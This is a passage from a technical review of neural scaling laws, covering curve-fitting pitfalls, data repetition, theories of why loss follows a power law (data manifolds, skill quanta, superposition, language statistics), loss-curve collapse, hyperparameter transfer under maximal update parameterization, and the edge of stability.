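Badly tuned small models cause a similar error. If the settings suit the large models in a series better than the small ones, the small models' losses are too high, so the fitted curve is too steep and the losses it predicts for larger models are too low. The warm-up in Kaplan's experiments was too long for the small models, although this distorted the estimate of the best model size more than the loss.

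The formula may also be too simple. Hoffmann's version uses one data exponent for networks of every size. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size in the Chinchilla data, most of the exponents fell between 0.3 and 0.6, and the mean squared error was about a sixth of the single formula's, though some improvement was inevitable because separate curves have many more constants. The group also trained a small neural network to predict the loss from N and D, which nearly halved the error on runs kept out of the fit. They recommend such methods over the formula.

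The recommendation is less convincing for extrapolation. The group chose the held-out runs at random, so most of them lie among the fitted ones, and the test mainly measures how well each method interpolates. Nothing in a flexible network's design ensures sensible predictions beyond the largest run. The methods hardly differ on the question developers care about most. The network gave exponents of 0.48 for parameters and 0.50 for tokens, and the formula gave 0.51 and 0.49.

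### Is it a power law at all?

Power laws and exponentials both fall steeply and then flatten, but they lead to very different forecasts. Under an exponential, each additional billion tokens removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss, whereas under a power law each doubling of the data does. An exponential therefore gets close to its floor quickly, after which more data barely helps, while a power law keeps falling slowly as data is added.

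Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponentials, giving each a floor. They trained small transformers, with two layers and a context of 100 tokens, on educational web pages. The power law's mean squared error was about 53 times lower than the best exponential's when the amount of data varied, and about 11 times lower when the number of parameters varied. In their other experiments, which used artificial sequences such as random walks, the power law's error was between 24 and about 390 times lower when the amount of data varied, judging by the averages printed with the charts. The paper's summary gives a range of 50 to 100.

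This rules out an exponential over the tested range. It is weaker evidence for a power law in particular, because an exponential is easy to rule out. Other slowly falling curves could fit about as well over a few orders of magnitude and then diverge from the power law beyond that range.

### Curves that bend

One such rival is a curve that follows one power law for a while and then changes to another. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for this in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). With a single break, it is

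L = E + b·C^(−c₀)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

The constant d is the compute at which the break occurs, and f sets how gradual it is. Well below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. Well above d, the bracket adds another power of C, and the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. Progress after the break slows if c₁ is negative and speeds up if it is positive. Each further break adds another bracket and three more constants.

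The broken law can describe plateaus and sudden improvements that a plain power law can't, but it doesn't always forecast better. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used it as one of several ways to predict benchmark accuracy from loss. Its average error was lower than that of a simple S-shaped curve on four of ten benchmarks and higher on the other six. Even with the true loss as input, both methods made errors about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on new runs of familiar models.

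A good fit gives little assurance that there is no sharp break beyond the largest fitted run, because the runs below a break contain almost no information about where it is or which way the curve will turn. GPT-4's loss showed no break between the small models and the large one, but that result covers only OpenAI's training recipe and test text.

### When the text runs short

One predictable cause of bending is repeated data. The standard formulas assume that every training token is new, but a developer who runs out of suitable text has to reuse some of it. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) therefore treats scaling with unlimited and limited data as separate subjects.

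*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to about four passes over the same text lowered the loss almost as much as new text would have. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all. A developer who counted every repeated token as new would therefore predict too low a loss, and the error would grow with each pass.

Where this bend occurs depends on how the developer trains the network. A large network that sees the same text many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text (overfitting). In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues assumed a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They found that much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training, let larger networks keep improving. Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions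 (ensembling) lowered the loss further.

Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, put these effects into one formula. U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of passes over them, and M the number of networks in the ensemble:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P·(R−1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ − F/(N^ν·U^ε·R^ρ)·(1−1/M)^μ

The first three terms are Hoffmann's formula, with UR as the number of tokens processed. The fourth is the penalty for overfitting, which is zero for a single pass and grows with the number of passes and with the network's size relative to the amount of unique text. The last is the benefit of ensembling, which is zero for a single network.

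With 5 trillion unique tokens, Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives a network of 250 billion parameters, however much compute is available, but under the new formula the best size keeps growing with compute. At 10²⁹ FLOP, about 170,000 times the compute used for Chinchilla, Vegesna and colleagues extrapolate to roughly 7,000 times as many parameters, counted across the whole ensemble.

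The direction of that advice is more trustworthy than the number. The formula has fourteen constants, compared with five in Hoffmann's, so there are more ways its errors can cancel within the fitted range but not outside it. The group reports that its rule for choosing settings stayed close to the best at 16 times the compute used to fit it. That is a useful check, but 10²⁹ FLOP is much further beyond the fitted range.

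Repetition can also mislead a developer with plenty of text. A small run that draws on a large collection will see almost nothing twice, while the final run may go through the best sources several times. The small runs would then overstate how useful a small, high-quality source will be in the final run. According to *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft's team dealt with this by reducing the data for its small runs so that they repeated text in the same pattern as the final run.

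### What changes the constant and what changes the exponent

Extrapolation also fails when the training recipe changes between the small runs and the large one. The size of the error depends on whether the change affects the constant A or the exponent α in the scaling law.

Suppose a better method makes training m times more efficient at every scale. Using C FLOP now has the same effect as using mC did before, and the reducible loss becomes

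A·(mC)^(−α) = (A·m^(−α))·C^(−α)

If a change to a model or its training alters only the constant in the scaling law, the line on logarithmic axes moves down but stays parallel to the original, so a gain measured in a small experiment will still be there in a large run. The network designs and optimizers that Hestness and colleagues compared behaved approximately like this.

Other methods help more as compute grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times more efficient at 10²⁵. If the efficiency multiplier m follows a power law in compute C between those points, it is proportional to about C^0.11, which raises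 a scaling exponent of 0.15 to about 0.167. A developer who tested the design only at 10²⁰ FLOP would see a 10% gain and might well abandon it.

The kind of training data can also change the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues trained the same kind of small transformer on real web text and on artificial text generated from the frequencies of neighbouring token pairs. The exponent for parameters averaged 0.98 on the artificial text and about 0.5 on the real text, while the exponent for the amount of data stayed near 0.5 on both. Simplifying the text therefore made extra parameters much more effective, but not extra tokens.

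Early signs suggest that the training method matters too. Maximal update parameterization is a set of rules for adjusting a network's starting values and learning rates as it gets wider, so that training changes its internal signals by a similar amount at every width. With these rules, the same group found an exponent for parameters of about 0.5 on web text, against 0.35 with the standard method. The best number of parameters then grew as C^0.42 and the number of tokens as C^0.58. If that held for large models, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would triple with every thousandfold increase in compute instead of staying at 20. However, the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and context length, so the training method may not explain the whole difference, and all the networks had only two or four layers.

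Some changes in the exponent come only from how parameters are counted, as does much of the gap between Kaplan's law and Hoffmann's. Barkeshli and colleagues saw the same effect in two-layer networks, where leaving embeddings out of the parameter count raised the exponent for the best model size from about 0.5 to 0.74.

How much one training recipe improves on another depends on the text used to test them. Magic estimates that its recipe needs 15 times less compute than the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra to reach the same loss on mathematics problems, and 35 times less on another test set.

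### What "law" means here

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) argues that scaling laws carry over from one technological regime to the next because the compute in the formula is "logical compute", an abstract measure of the work a model does that leaves out many details of how machines carry it out. On this view, cheaper chips or better software can reduce the practical cost of each step along the curve without changing the curve.

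The same formula has held across several generations of hardware, network designs and kinds of data. But the values needed for a forecast, namely the floor, the constant and sometimes the exponent, depend on the training recipe and the test text. A neural scaling law is therefore a regularity within one way of training, measured between the smallest and largest runs in the fit. Past the largest run it is a forecast, and a developer who changes the data or the training method while scaling up has to check with new runs that the old curve still applies.

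## Why loss should follow a power law

A theory that predicted the exponent would show how much a new kind of data or network could improve it, and where loss might depart from the power law. Several theories now exist, but they differ on whether the power law comes from the data, the network or the training process.

Learning from examples produces a power law even in a simple case. Suppose a program estimates the probability of each possible next token by counting how often it appeared in D examples. The typical error shrinks as 1/√D. Near its lowest point, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the reducible loss shrinks as (1/√D)², or 1/D. The exponent is 1, so doubling the data halves the reducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues derive this result for cross-entropy loss and use it as a baseline.

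Language models improve much more slowly, with exponents between about 0.05 and 0.4, depending on the resource and on whether the fit includes a loss floor. A theory has to explain both why loss follows a power law and why the exponent is so small.

### Dividing a surface more finely

A photograph contains millions of numbers, but photographs of one face may differ in only a few respects, such as angle, distance and lighting. They lie on a surface with few dimensions (a manifold) inside the space of possible images. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that a network maps its data onto such a surface and uses extra parameters to divide it into smaller regions.

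The exponent follows from simple geometry. Cut a surface of dimension d into small cubes with sides of length s. The number of cubes is s^(−d), and if each one needs a fixed number of parameters, N is proportional to s^(−d). Within each cube, the network approximates a smooth function by a straight piece. The gap between a smooth curve and a straight piece grows as s², so the squared error grows as s⁴. Since s is proportional to N^(−1/d),

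L − E ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d), which gives α ≈ 4/d

The same exponent applies to cross-entropy loss because its reducible part also grows as the square of a small error. The straight pieces are realistic for networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

In high dimensions, loss falls slowly as parameters are added. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters, which is 2 times for d = 4, 32 times for d = 20 and nearly 10,000 times for d = 53. This would explain why the laws hold over so many orders of magnitude, since even a modest gain in resolution takes an enormous increase in size. It would also explain why different network designs have similar slopes, if the dimension depends mainly on the data and the task.

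Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by measuring α and d separately. They generated data with a "teacher", a network with random parameters whose output depended on 2 to 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate it. They calculated α from the students' losses. To estimate d, they recorded the activity in each student's last hidden layer for 12,000 inputs and compared the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a high-dimensional space these distances are usually almost equal, because most of a ball's volume lies near its edge. The measured d was close to 4/α.

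Two variations make this more convincing. When the loss was the error raised to the power p instead of squared, the exponent was 2p/d, as predicted. The researchers also added together the outputs of two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six. The combined data had a dimension close to the sum of the two, but the exponent matched the larger of the two dimensions alone, as the theory predicts for a student that handles the two parts separately.

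The evidence from real data is weaker. The formula fitted small image classifiers well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but the power laws were less clear on three other image sets. For language, the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan's group measured implies a dimension of about 53, but the last layer of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model had a dimension of at least 90. This is consistent with the theory, because α can exceed 4/d if the function has special structure, but a test that only requires α to be at least 4/d is easy to pass. The estimates of dimension are also unreliable above about 20, and tokens from a single passage gave a dimension of only about 7, so text may not have a single dimension. The mismatch is worse when the fit includes a floor, as Hoffmann's does, because its exponent of 0.34 for parameters implies only about 12 dimensions.

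*A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023) describes a simple task on which trained networks follow a scaling law that the 4/d argument doesn't predict.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the geometric argument to the amount of data. As examples fill the surface, the distance from a new point to the nearest one shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent for data is also about 4/d. They combined this with the averaging argument behind the 1/D baseline to get four cases:

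| What grows | What stays fixed | Exponent | Source of the remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A network with far fewer parameters than examples | 1 | Random variation in the sample |
| Network width | A dataset far smaller than the network | 1 | Random variation between networks |
| Data | A network so large that its size is no limit | About 4/d | Gaps between examples |
| Parameters | A dataset so large that its size is no limit | About 4/d | Regions that are too coarse |

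In the first two cases, which Bahri and colleagues call variance-limited, the loss approaches the best that the fixed network or dataset allows. They tested these cases with networks of about 1,000 parameters and datasets of about 100 examples, and found exponents close to 1 for every combination of design, dataset and loss that they tried. The other two cases, called resolution-limited, are closer to how developers train large models. In these cases, the exponents matched 4/d well in the teacher experiments, but the relationship was less clear on standard image sets.

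The image experiments suggest that the exponent for data depends more on the inputs than on the task. Merging the 100 categories of one image collection into fewer, broader ones left the exponent unchanged, but adding random noise to the images changed it substantially.

### Learning skills in order of use

Text is a sequence of separate tokens, so it is less obvious that it forms a smooth surface. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead suppose that prediction depends on many separate facts and skills, which they call quanta, and that a network either has or hasn't learned each one. One quantum might be the capital of France, and another a method for adding numbers. In their model, the network learns the most frequently used quanta first, and the quanta's frequencies of use follow a power law.

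Number the skills from most to least used, and suppose that each token depends on exactly one. The share of tokens that depend on skill k is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k and makes the shares add up to 1. Let the average loss on a token be a if the network has the skill it needs and b if it doesn't. A network that has learned the first n skills then has a loss of

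L = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum runs over all the skills that the network lacks. For large n, an integral approximates it well. Integrating k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity gives n^(−α)/α, so

L − a ≈ (b − a)/(α·ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α)

The floor is a, and the reducible loss is a power law in the number of skills learned.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for parameters is α. Suppose a network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. A training set of D tokens contains about D·p_k examples of skill k, so the last skill the network learns is the one for which D·p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), so the exponent for data is α/(α+1), which is smaller than α. If α = 0.4, for example, learning twice as many skills cuts the reducible loss by 24%. This requires twice as many parameters but about 2.6 times as much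 data, because the additional skills are rarer.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that meets these assumptions. Each input contained a label for one of 500 subtasks and a string of 100 bits. For each subtask, the network had to report whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed the power law above with α = 0.4. As the group added parameters, data or training steps, average loss fell roughly as the theory predicts. The exponents were near 0.4 for parameters, where the trend was noisier, and near 0.29 for data and training steps. On each subtask, loss stayed high until the network reached a certain size or amount of data and then dropped sharply, so the smooth decline in average loss came from averaging many sudden drops.

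This shows that the mechanism can work if the data have the right structure. To look for it in language, the group measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. Average loss followed a power law in size for six of the seven models, with an exponent of 0.083. Loss on a few tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. The group suggests that most tokens depend on many skills. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute because a smooth curve for a single token no longer counts against it.

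Michaud and colleagues also grouped tokens that seemed to need the same skill, using the models' gradients, which are the adjustments each token would make to the parameters. They tentatively found that the group sizes followed a power law consistent with the measured exponent. However, that exponent nearly doubles if the fit includes a floor, so the agreement may depend on the choice of fit.

The theory also predicts how the two exponents are related, but the prediction is close to only one of three fits. For Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076, the theory gives a data exponent of 0.071, but Kaplan's group measured 0.095. For Hoffmann's published 0.34, it gives 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. For the corrected fit of the same runs, it gives 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.366. In this theory the data exponent can never exceed the parameter exponent, but it does in two of these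 three fits. The theory assumes that every skill needs the same number of parameters or examples, which may explain the mismatch.

### Models that can be solved exactly

The sum over unlearned skills also appears in the much older mathematics of linear models. A linear model passes the input through a fixed set of features, and training adjusts only the weight on each one. The independent patterns among these features can be ranked by how much they vary across the data, from most to least. If the variance of pattern i falls as i^(−(1+a)), and D examples are enough to learn roughly the first D patterns, the remaining error is the sum of the variances of the unlearned patterns, which is proportional to D^(−a). This is the same calculation as for skills, with variance in place of frequency.

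Bahri and colleagues use this model to connect the power law to geometry. If the features vary smoothly over a surface of dimension d, the variances provably fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)), where t measures how smooth the features are. In the typical case they fall no faster, and the loss exponent is t/d. A power law in the variances and a surface of low dimension can therefore be two descriptions of the same data. In this model, the loss also falls with the same exponent in parameters as in data.

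Maloney, Roberts and Sully's *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) solves a related model in which hidden features with power-law variances generate the data. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan's *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) also models the course of training. Such models make every assumption explicit, but they take a power law in the data as given and show how it carries over to the loss.

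They also leave out an important effect of training, which changes a real network's internal features to suit the data, whereas a linear model's features stay fixed. Simon and colleagues note that this is why linear approximations of networks often overestimate how much data the networks need to learn.

### Packing features into a limited space

Superposition is an explanation based on how a network stores information. A layer with m units has only m mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent far more than m features if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, because activity that represents one feature also produces a weak signal for others.

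A rough calculation shows how this could produce a power law. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If the interference adds a loss proportional to the squared overlap, doubling the layer's width m halves that loss. If a network keeps its proportions as it grows, its parameter count N grows roughly as the cube of its width, so the loss would fall as N^(−1/3).

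This calculation does not require feature frequencies to follow a power law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) make that case in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* summarises their result as showing that superposition can produce power-law scaling even if the input features have no power-law structure.

The predicted exponent of one third is close to Hoffmann's 0.34 for parameters, but this is weak evidence for the argument because the prediction depends on how a developer enlarges the network. If only the width grows, the parameter count rises roughly as the square of the width, and the same argument gives an exponent of one half.

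### Predicting the exponent from the text itself

The theories so far explain exponents using quantities that are hard to measure in real text, such as the dimension of a surface or the frequency of a skill. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, explains the data exponent using two properties of the text that researchers can estimate. The explanation applies when the network is large enough that its size is not the limit.

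One property is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. The group compared how often each pair of tokens occurred n places apart with how often it would occur by chance. The strongest such correlation falls roughly as n^(−β). The other property is how much a longer context helps predict the next token. The uncertainty about that token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its limit roughly as n^(−γ).

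The amount of data decides how far back a model can usefully look. A correlation estimated from D tokens has a random error of about 1/√D, so a model can detect a connection at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than that. The greatest usable distance n* is where the two are equal:

(n*)^(−β) ∝ D^(−1/2), so n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the model makes good use of all the tokens within that distance, the remaining reducible loss comes from what it can't yet use further back:

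L − E ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The predicted exponent is γ/(2β), and it contains no constant that the researchers can adjust to fit the learning curve.

They tested it on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each one they trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of text:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
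|---|---|---|
| γ, from the decay of uncertainty | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β, from the decay of correlations | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Range of the prediction (one standard error either way) | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured, first 5 points on the learning curve (95% interval) | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, longest fit: 12 and 8 points (95% interval) | 0.149–0.175 | 0.147–0.161 |

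On TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much text and cuts the reducible loss by about 20%. The measured exponent drifts below the predicted value as the fit includes more data, though the ranges still overlap. Some drift is to be expected, since a model can't use more context than it receives.

The group also ran a harder test, measuring the loss separately for predictions based on n tokens of context, with n = 1, 2 and so on. This gives a family of quite different learning curves. If the theory is right, dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should bring all the curves together. Using the values of β and γ already measured, they did come together for both collections, with one exception. For a network modelled on Meta's LLaMA and trained on TinyStories, the curves lined up better with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88.

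Researchers can measure β from the text alone by counting pairs of tokens. Measuring γ this way would involve far too many possible contexts, so the group estimated it from the losses of trained models. This means they used one aspect of a network's performance to predict another. Several kinds of network gave similar values of γ, which supports treating it as a property of the text. The WikiText estimate uses only three points.

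The fits for γ and for the learning curves also use straight lines on logarithmic axes, without a floor. That makes the comparison between prediction and measurement consistent, but the exponents can't be compared directly with Hoffmann's.

The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. If the model learns this slowly, that slower learning sets the exponent. The group found that learning was fast enough for contexts of up to 12 tokens, but it expects the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models with fixed features. The largest networks it trained on WikiText had about 600 million parameters, and the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens. Leading models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once, so the theory's success with a few sentences of context may not carry over to them.

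### Power laws from random walks

Language contains many power laws. For instance, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank (Zipf's law). Many theories trace the scaling law to power laws in the data, but Barkeshli and colleagues found scaling laws even with data that contain no power laws.

One experiment used a graph of 8,192 points, with about 53,000 pairs linked at random. A program walked around the graph, moving at each step to a neighbour chosen uniformly at random. The points it visited formed a sequence of tokens, and small transformers were trained to predict the next one. All the points had similar numbers of neighbours, so none was far more common than the rest, and correlations along the walk decayed exponentially. The loss still followed a power law with a floor. The average exponents were 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. On a graph of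 1,000 points, both were about 0.67.

The group then moved step by step from this simple setting towards real language. It began with the text generated from token pairs, then used text from transformers with one or two layers that it had trained on web pages. In each case, two-layer transformers learned to predict the result:

| Training sequences | Estimated floor, nats per token | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
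|---|---|---|---|
| Text generated from token pairs | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web pages | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

These results weaken the claim that a power law in the loss requires one in the data. Giving a few points in the graph far more links than the rest, so that the links followed a power law, left the results broadly similar and made the fit for parameters somewhat worse. But the results don't show that the data are irrelevant, because the exponents changed with the text even though the kind of network and the training method stayed the same.

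Predicting a random walk only requires a table of which point follows which, and a program that built one by counting transitions would have a data exponent of 1. The transformers' data exponents were lower, so their slower progress must come partly from how they learn. Barkeshli's group suggests that larger networks may be easier to optimise, reaching a given loss in fewer steps. They think small networks often fall short because training doesn't reach a good solution that the network could represent. With perfect training at every size, the power law in parameters might disappear. Alternatively, power laws might develop inside the network during training even if the data have none.

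The random-walk results call for caution because they depended on careful tuning, and most of the fitted exponents changed with the range of points in the fit. In the parameter fits on the larger graph, the power law's mean squared error was only about seven times lower than an exponential's, a much smaller margin than in the data fits. Simple averaging also produces exponents near 1, while the much smaller exponents of real language are harder to explain.

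### Which explanations can be true together

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) shows how the continuous surface and the separate skills could both arise from the same source. It uses percolation theory, the study of how random links join points into clusters. In some conditions, the data form many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and each cluster acts like a skill. In others, the loss depends on how finely the network can approximate the data distribution, as in the geometric theory. The percolation model also implies that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel, which fits the finding that most tokens in the Pythia experiment improved at several model sizes.

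The skills theory and the theory based on language statistics both predict the data exponent, but they differ about what a model gains from more data. According to the skills theory, it learns rarer skills, while according to the other, it learns to use more distant context. Both could be right if the rarer skills are also the ones that need longer contexts. Otherwise, the way the learning curves come together favours the context explanation, at least for small models and short passages.

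Superposition could be compatible with either explanation, since it concerns how a network stores features and they concern what it learns. It conflicts with them only if it is meant to explain the parameter exponent completely. If the geometry of overlapping features alone set that exponent, changing the training text should not affect it, but it did in experiments by Barkeshli's group. The networks in those experiments had only two layers, and superposition may matter more in large networks.

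*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) still describes structure in the data as a leading hypothesis, but adds that exponents can change with how the data is prepared and whether the network learns its own features. Most of the evidence fits the view that several mechanisms can each produce a power law, and that the data and the training method together set its slope. The shape of the curve is therefore poor evidence for any one mechanism. A theory has to predict the exponent, and preferably how it changes when researchers alter the data.

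By that standard, the theory based on language statistics has gone furthest, but it covers only how loss scales with data. None of these theories predicts the parameter or compute exponent of a leading language model from measurements of its text and design. They also don't predict the constant A, which determines how much compute a particular loss requires.

They also give little indication of where a law might bend. Sharma and Kaplan describe one possibility, in which the data surface is shaped like a pancake, broad in some dimensions and very thin in others. A small network would treat the surface as flat. Once a larger network had divided the broad dimensions finely enough, it could improve further only by resolving the thin ones too. The effective dimension would then rise and the exponent would fall, and the losses of smaller networks might not show this in advance.

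## Regularities in the course of training and across different networks

Besides measuring a network's final loss, researchers can track the loss throughout training, find the settings that work best, measure the shape of the loss surface around the network's parameters, and compare the internal signals of different networks. Some of the resulting quantities are about as regular as the final loss, and a few follow rules that theory can explain.

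### Whole loss curves

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters to predict the next token in encoded images or chess games. Each model got roughly the compute-optimal number of tokens for its size. The loss curves differed in length and height but seemed to have the same shape, so the group rescaled them. They measured progress as the fraction x of the run completed, subtracted the estimated floor E, and divided by the reducible loss at the end of the same run:

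ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E)

Rescaling makes every curve end at 1 but doesn't guarantee that the rest will match. The curves for all model sizes still fell almost exactly on top of one another, which the group calls collapse.

The scaling law itself explains much of this. At the end of a compute-optimal run, the penalties for limited size and limited data are in the ratio β to α, where α is the exponent for parameters and β the exponent for data. At fraction x of the run, the size penalty is the same but the data penalty is x^(−β) times larger. If the learning rate is constant, therefore,

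ℓ(x) = (β + α·x^(−β)) / (α + β)

The number of parameters cancels out, so with the exponents from the corrected Chinchilla fit (0.348 and 0.366), the reducible loss of a model of any size would be 1.64 times its final value a tenth of the way through training and 1.14 times halfway through. Lowering the learning rate during training changes the shape of the loss curve, but Qiu and colleagues' model of training noise predicts nearly the same change at every model size.

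When the learning rate fell to zero, the rescaled curves of different models matched even more closely. For up to the last half of training, they differed less than the ordinary loss curves of one model trained from different random starting values. Part of this precision comes from dividing by each run's own final loss. A run whose loss is high by chance late in training usually also ends with a high loss, so the division cancels much of the chance variation.

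Collapse is a more sensitive test of the training settings than the final loss. One experiment used the same learning rate for networks of every width. The smaller networks finished with almost the same loss as networks with properly adjusted learning rates, but their rescaled curves no longer matched.

*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Cerebras, extended the result to language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves collapsed only when models of every size had the same number of tokens per parameter, the same shape of learning-rate schedule, and the same fraction of the run over which the optimizer in effect averages its updates. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models, which differ in tokens per parameter and in this averaging fraction, did not collapse. Bergsma's group got the best match without subtracting a floor from the loss,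 whereas Qiu's group needed to subtract one, so there is no single correct rescaling yet.

At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models' training-loss curves stopped matching late in training, because loss was falling faster on the training text than on held-out text. The held-out loss curves continued to match.

Bergsma and colleagues used collapse to find a fault in a 1.8-billion-parameter run. The ordinary loss curve showed a problem only after 90% of training, but comparison with a smaller model's rescaled curve showed that it had begun at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of machines. The cause was a numerical error in the code that computed the loss. They also used small models' curves to predict larger models' final losses from partial runs. This identified a nearly optimal weight decay after 30% of training in one test and 10% in another.

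### Settings that carry over to wider networks

Trying many learning rates on a very large model takes too much compute, and the best rate for a small model may not suit a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Yang and colleagues, reports that widening a simple image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units per layer changed the best learning rate by roughly a factor of ten. With the scaling rules of maximal update parameterization, the best rate stayed almost the same.

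Theorists explain this by imagining a network with infinitely many units in each layer. Each unit adds up signals from the n units in the layer below. Before training, these signals are random and partly cancel, so their sum typically grows as √n. Dividing by √n keeps the sum's typical size constant, and by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a fixed bell curve as n increases. Theorists can then describe the whole population of units without following each one.

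Training disturbs this balance because the updates to the weights all push the output in the same direction. Their effects add up instead of cancelling, and the sum grows in proportion to n. At the same learning rate, an update could therefore have 32 times the effect in a network 32 times wider. For the common optimizer Adam, the rules compensate by dividing the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width. As the width grows, the effect of an update then approaches a fixed limit, and so does the best learning rate before division. A moderately wide network is already close to that limit, so the rate that works best for it also suits a much wider one.

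The scaling of the output layer's starting weights determines what kind of limit a network approaches as its width n grows. Simon and colleagues explain that if these weights shrink as 1/√n, the internal features barely change during training, and an infinitely wide network behaves like the linear models discussed earlier. If they shrink as 1/n, as in maximal update parameterization, the network still learns new features.

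A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning took only 7% as much compute as the full training run.

The theory may hold only at the start of training. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured the coordination directly in language models similar to Meta's LLaMA and found that the extra effect of wide layers disappeared soon after training began. From then on, an update should change the weights by the same percentage at every width, but the rules prescribe smaller percentages for wider networks.

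Kosson's group found that weight decay corrects this, as long as it does not weaken along with the learning rate. Late in training, the percentage change per update is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. Dividing η by four for a network four times as wide therefore halves the percentage change, but also multiplying λ by four keeps it constant. The group concludes that the width rules act mainly as an extra warm-up, and it was able to largely replace them with a stronger ordinary warm-up.

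The best rate also carries over less well when something other than width changes:

- **Depth:** In tests on image classifiers, *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that settings transferred well to wider networks but not to a much deeper one. Bergsma's group used an extended set of rules that covers depth too.
- **Length of training:** *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer runs need a lower peak learning rate, and adjusts for this with a cube-root rule. A run eight times longer would need about half the rate, although the experiment covered only a fourfold range of lengths.

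### Curvature at the edge of stability

A network's loss surface gives the loss at every setting of its parameters. The sharpness at a point is the surface's curvature in its most steeply curved direction. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained several kinds of network with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set for every update. Simon and colleagues recount that sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stayed close to that value for the rest of training. Halving the learning rate therefore doubled the level at which sharpness settled.

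The number 2 comes from a simple calculation. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature a, the loss is approximately ½ax², where x is the distance from the bottom. The slope is ax, so one update changes x to

x − η·ax = (1 − ηa)·x

If ηa is between 0 and 2, the distance shrinks. Above 2, every step overshoots the bottom and lands further away on the other side. With η = 0.1, the boundary is at a sharpness of 20:

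| Sharpness | Each step multiplies x by | Distance after 10 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 0.001 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.35 |
| 20 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 2.59 |

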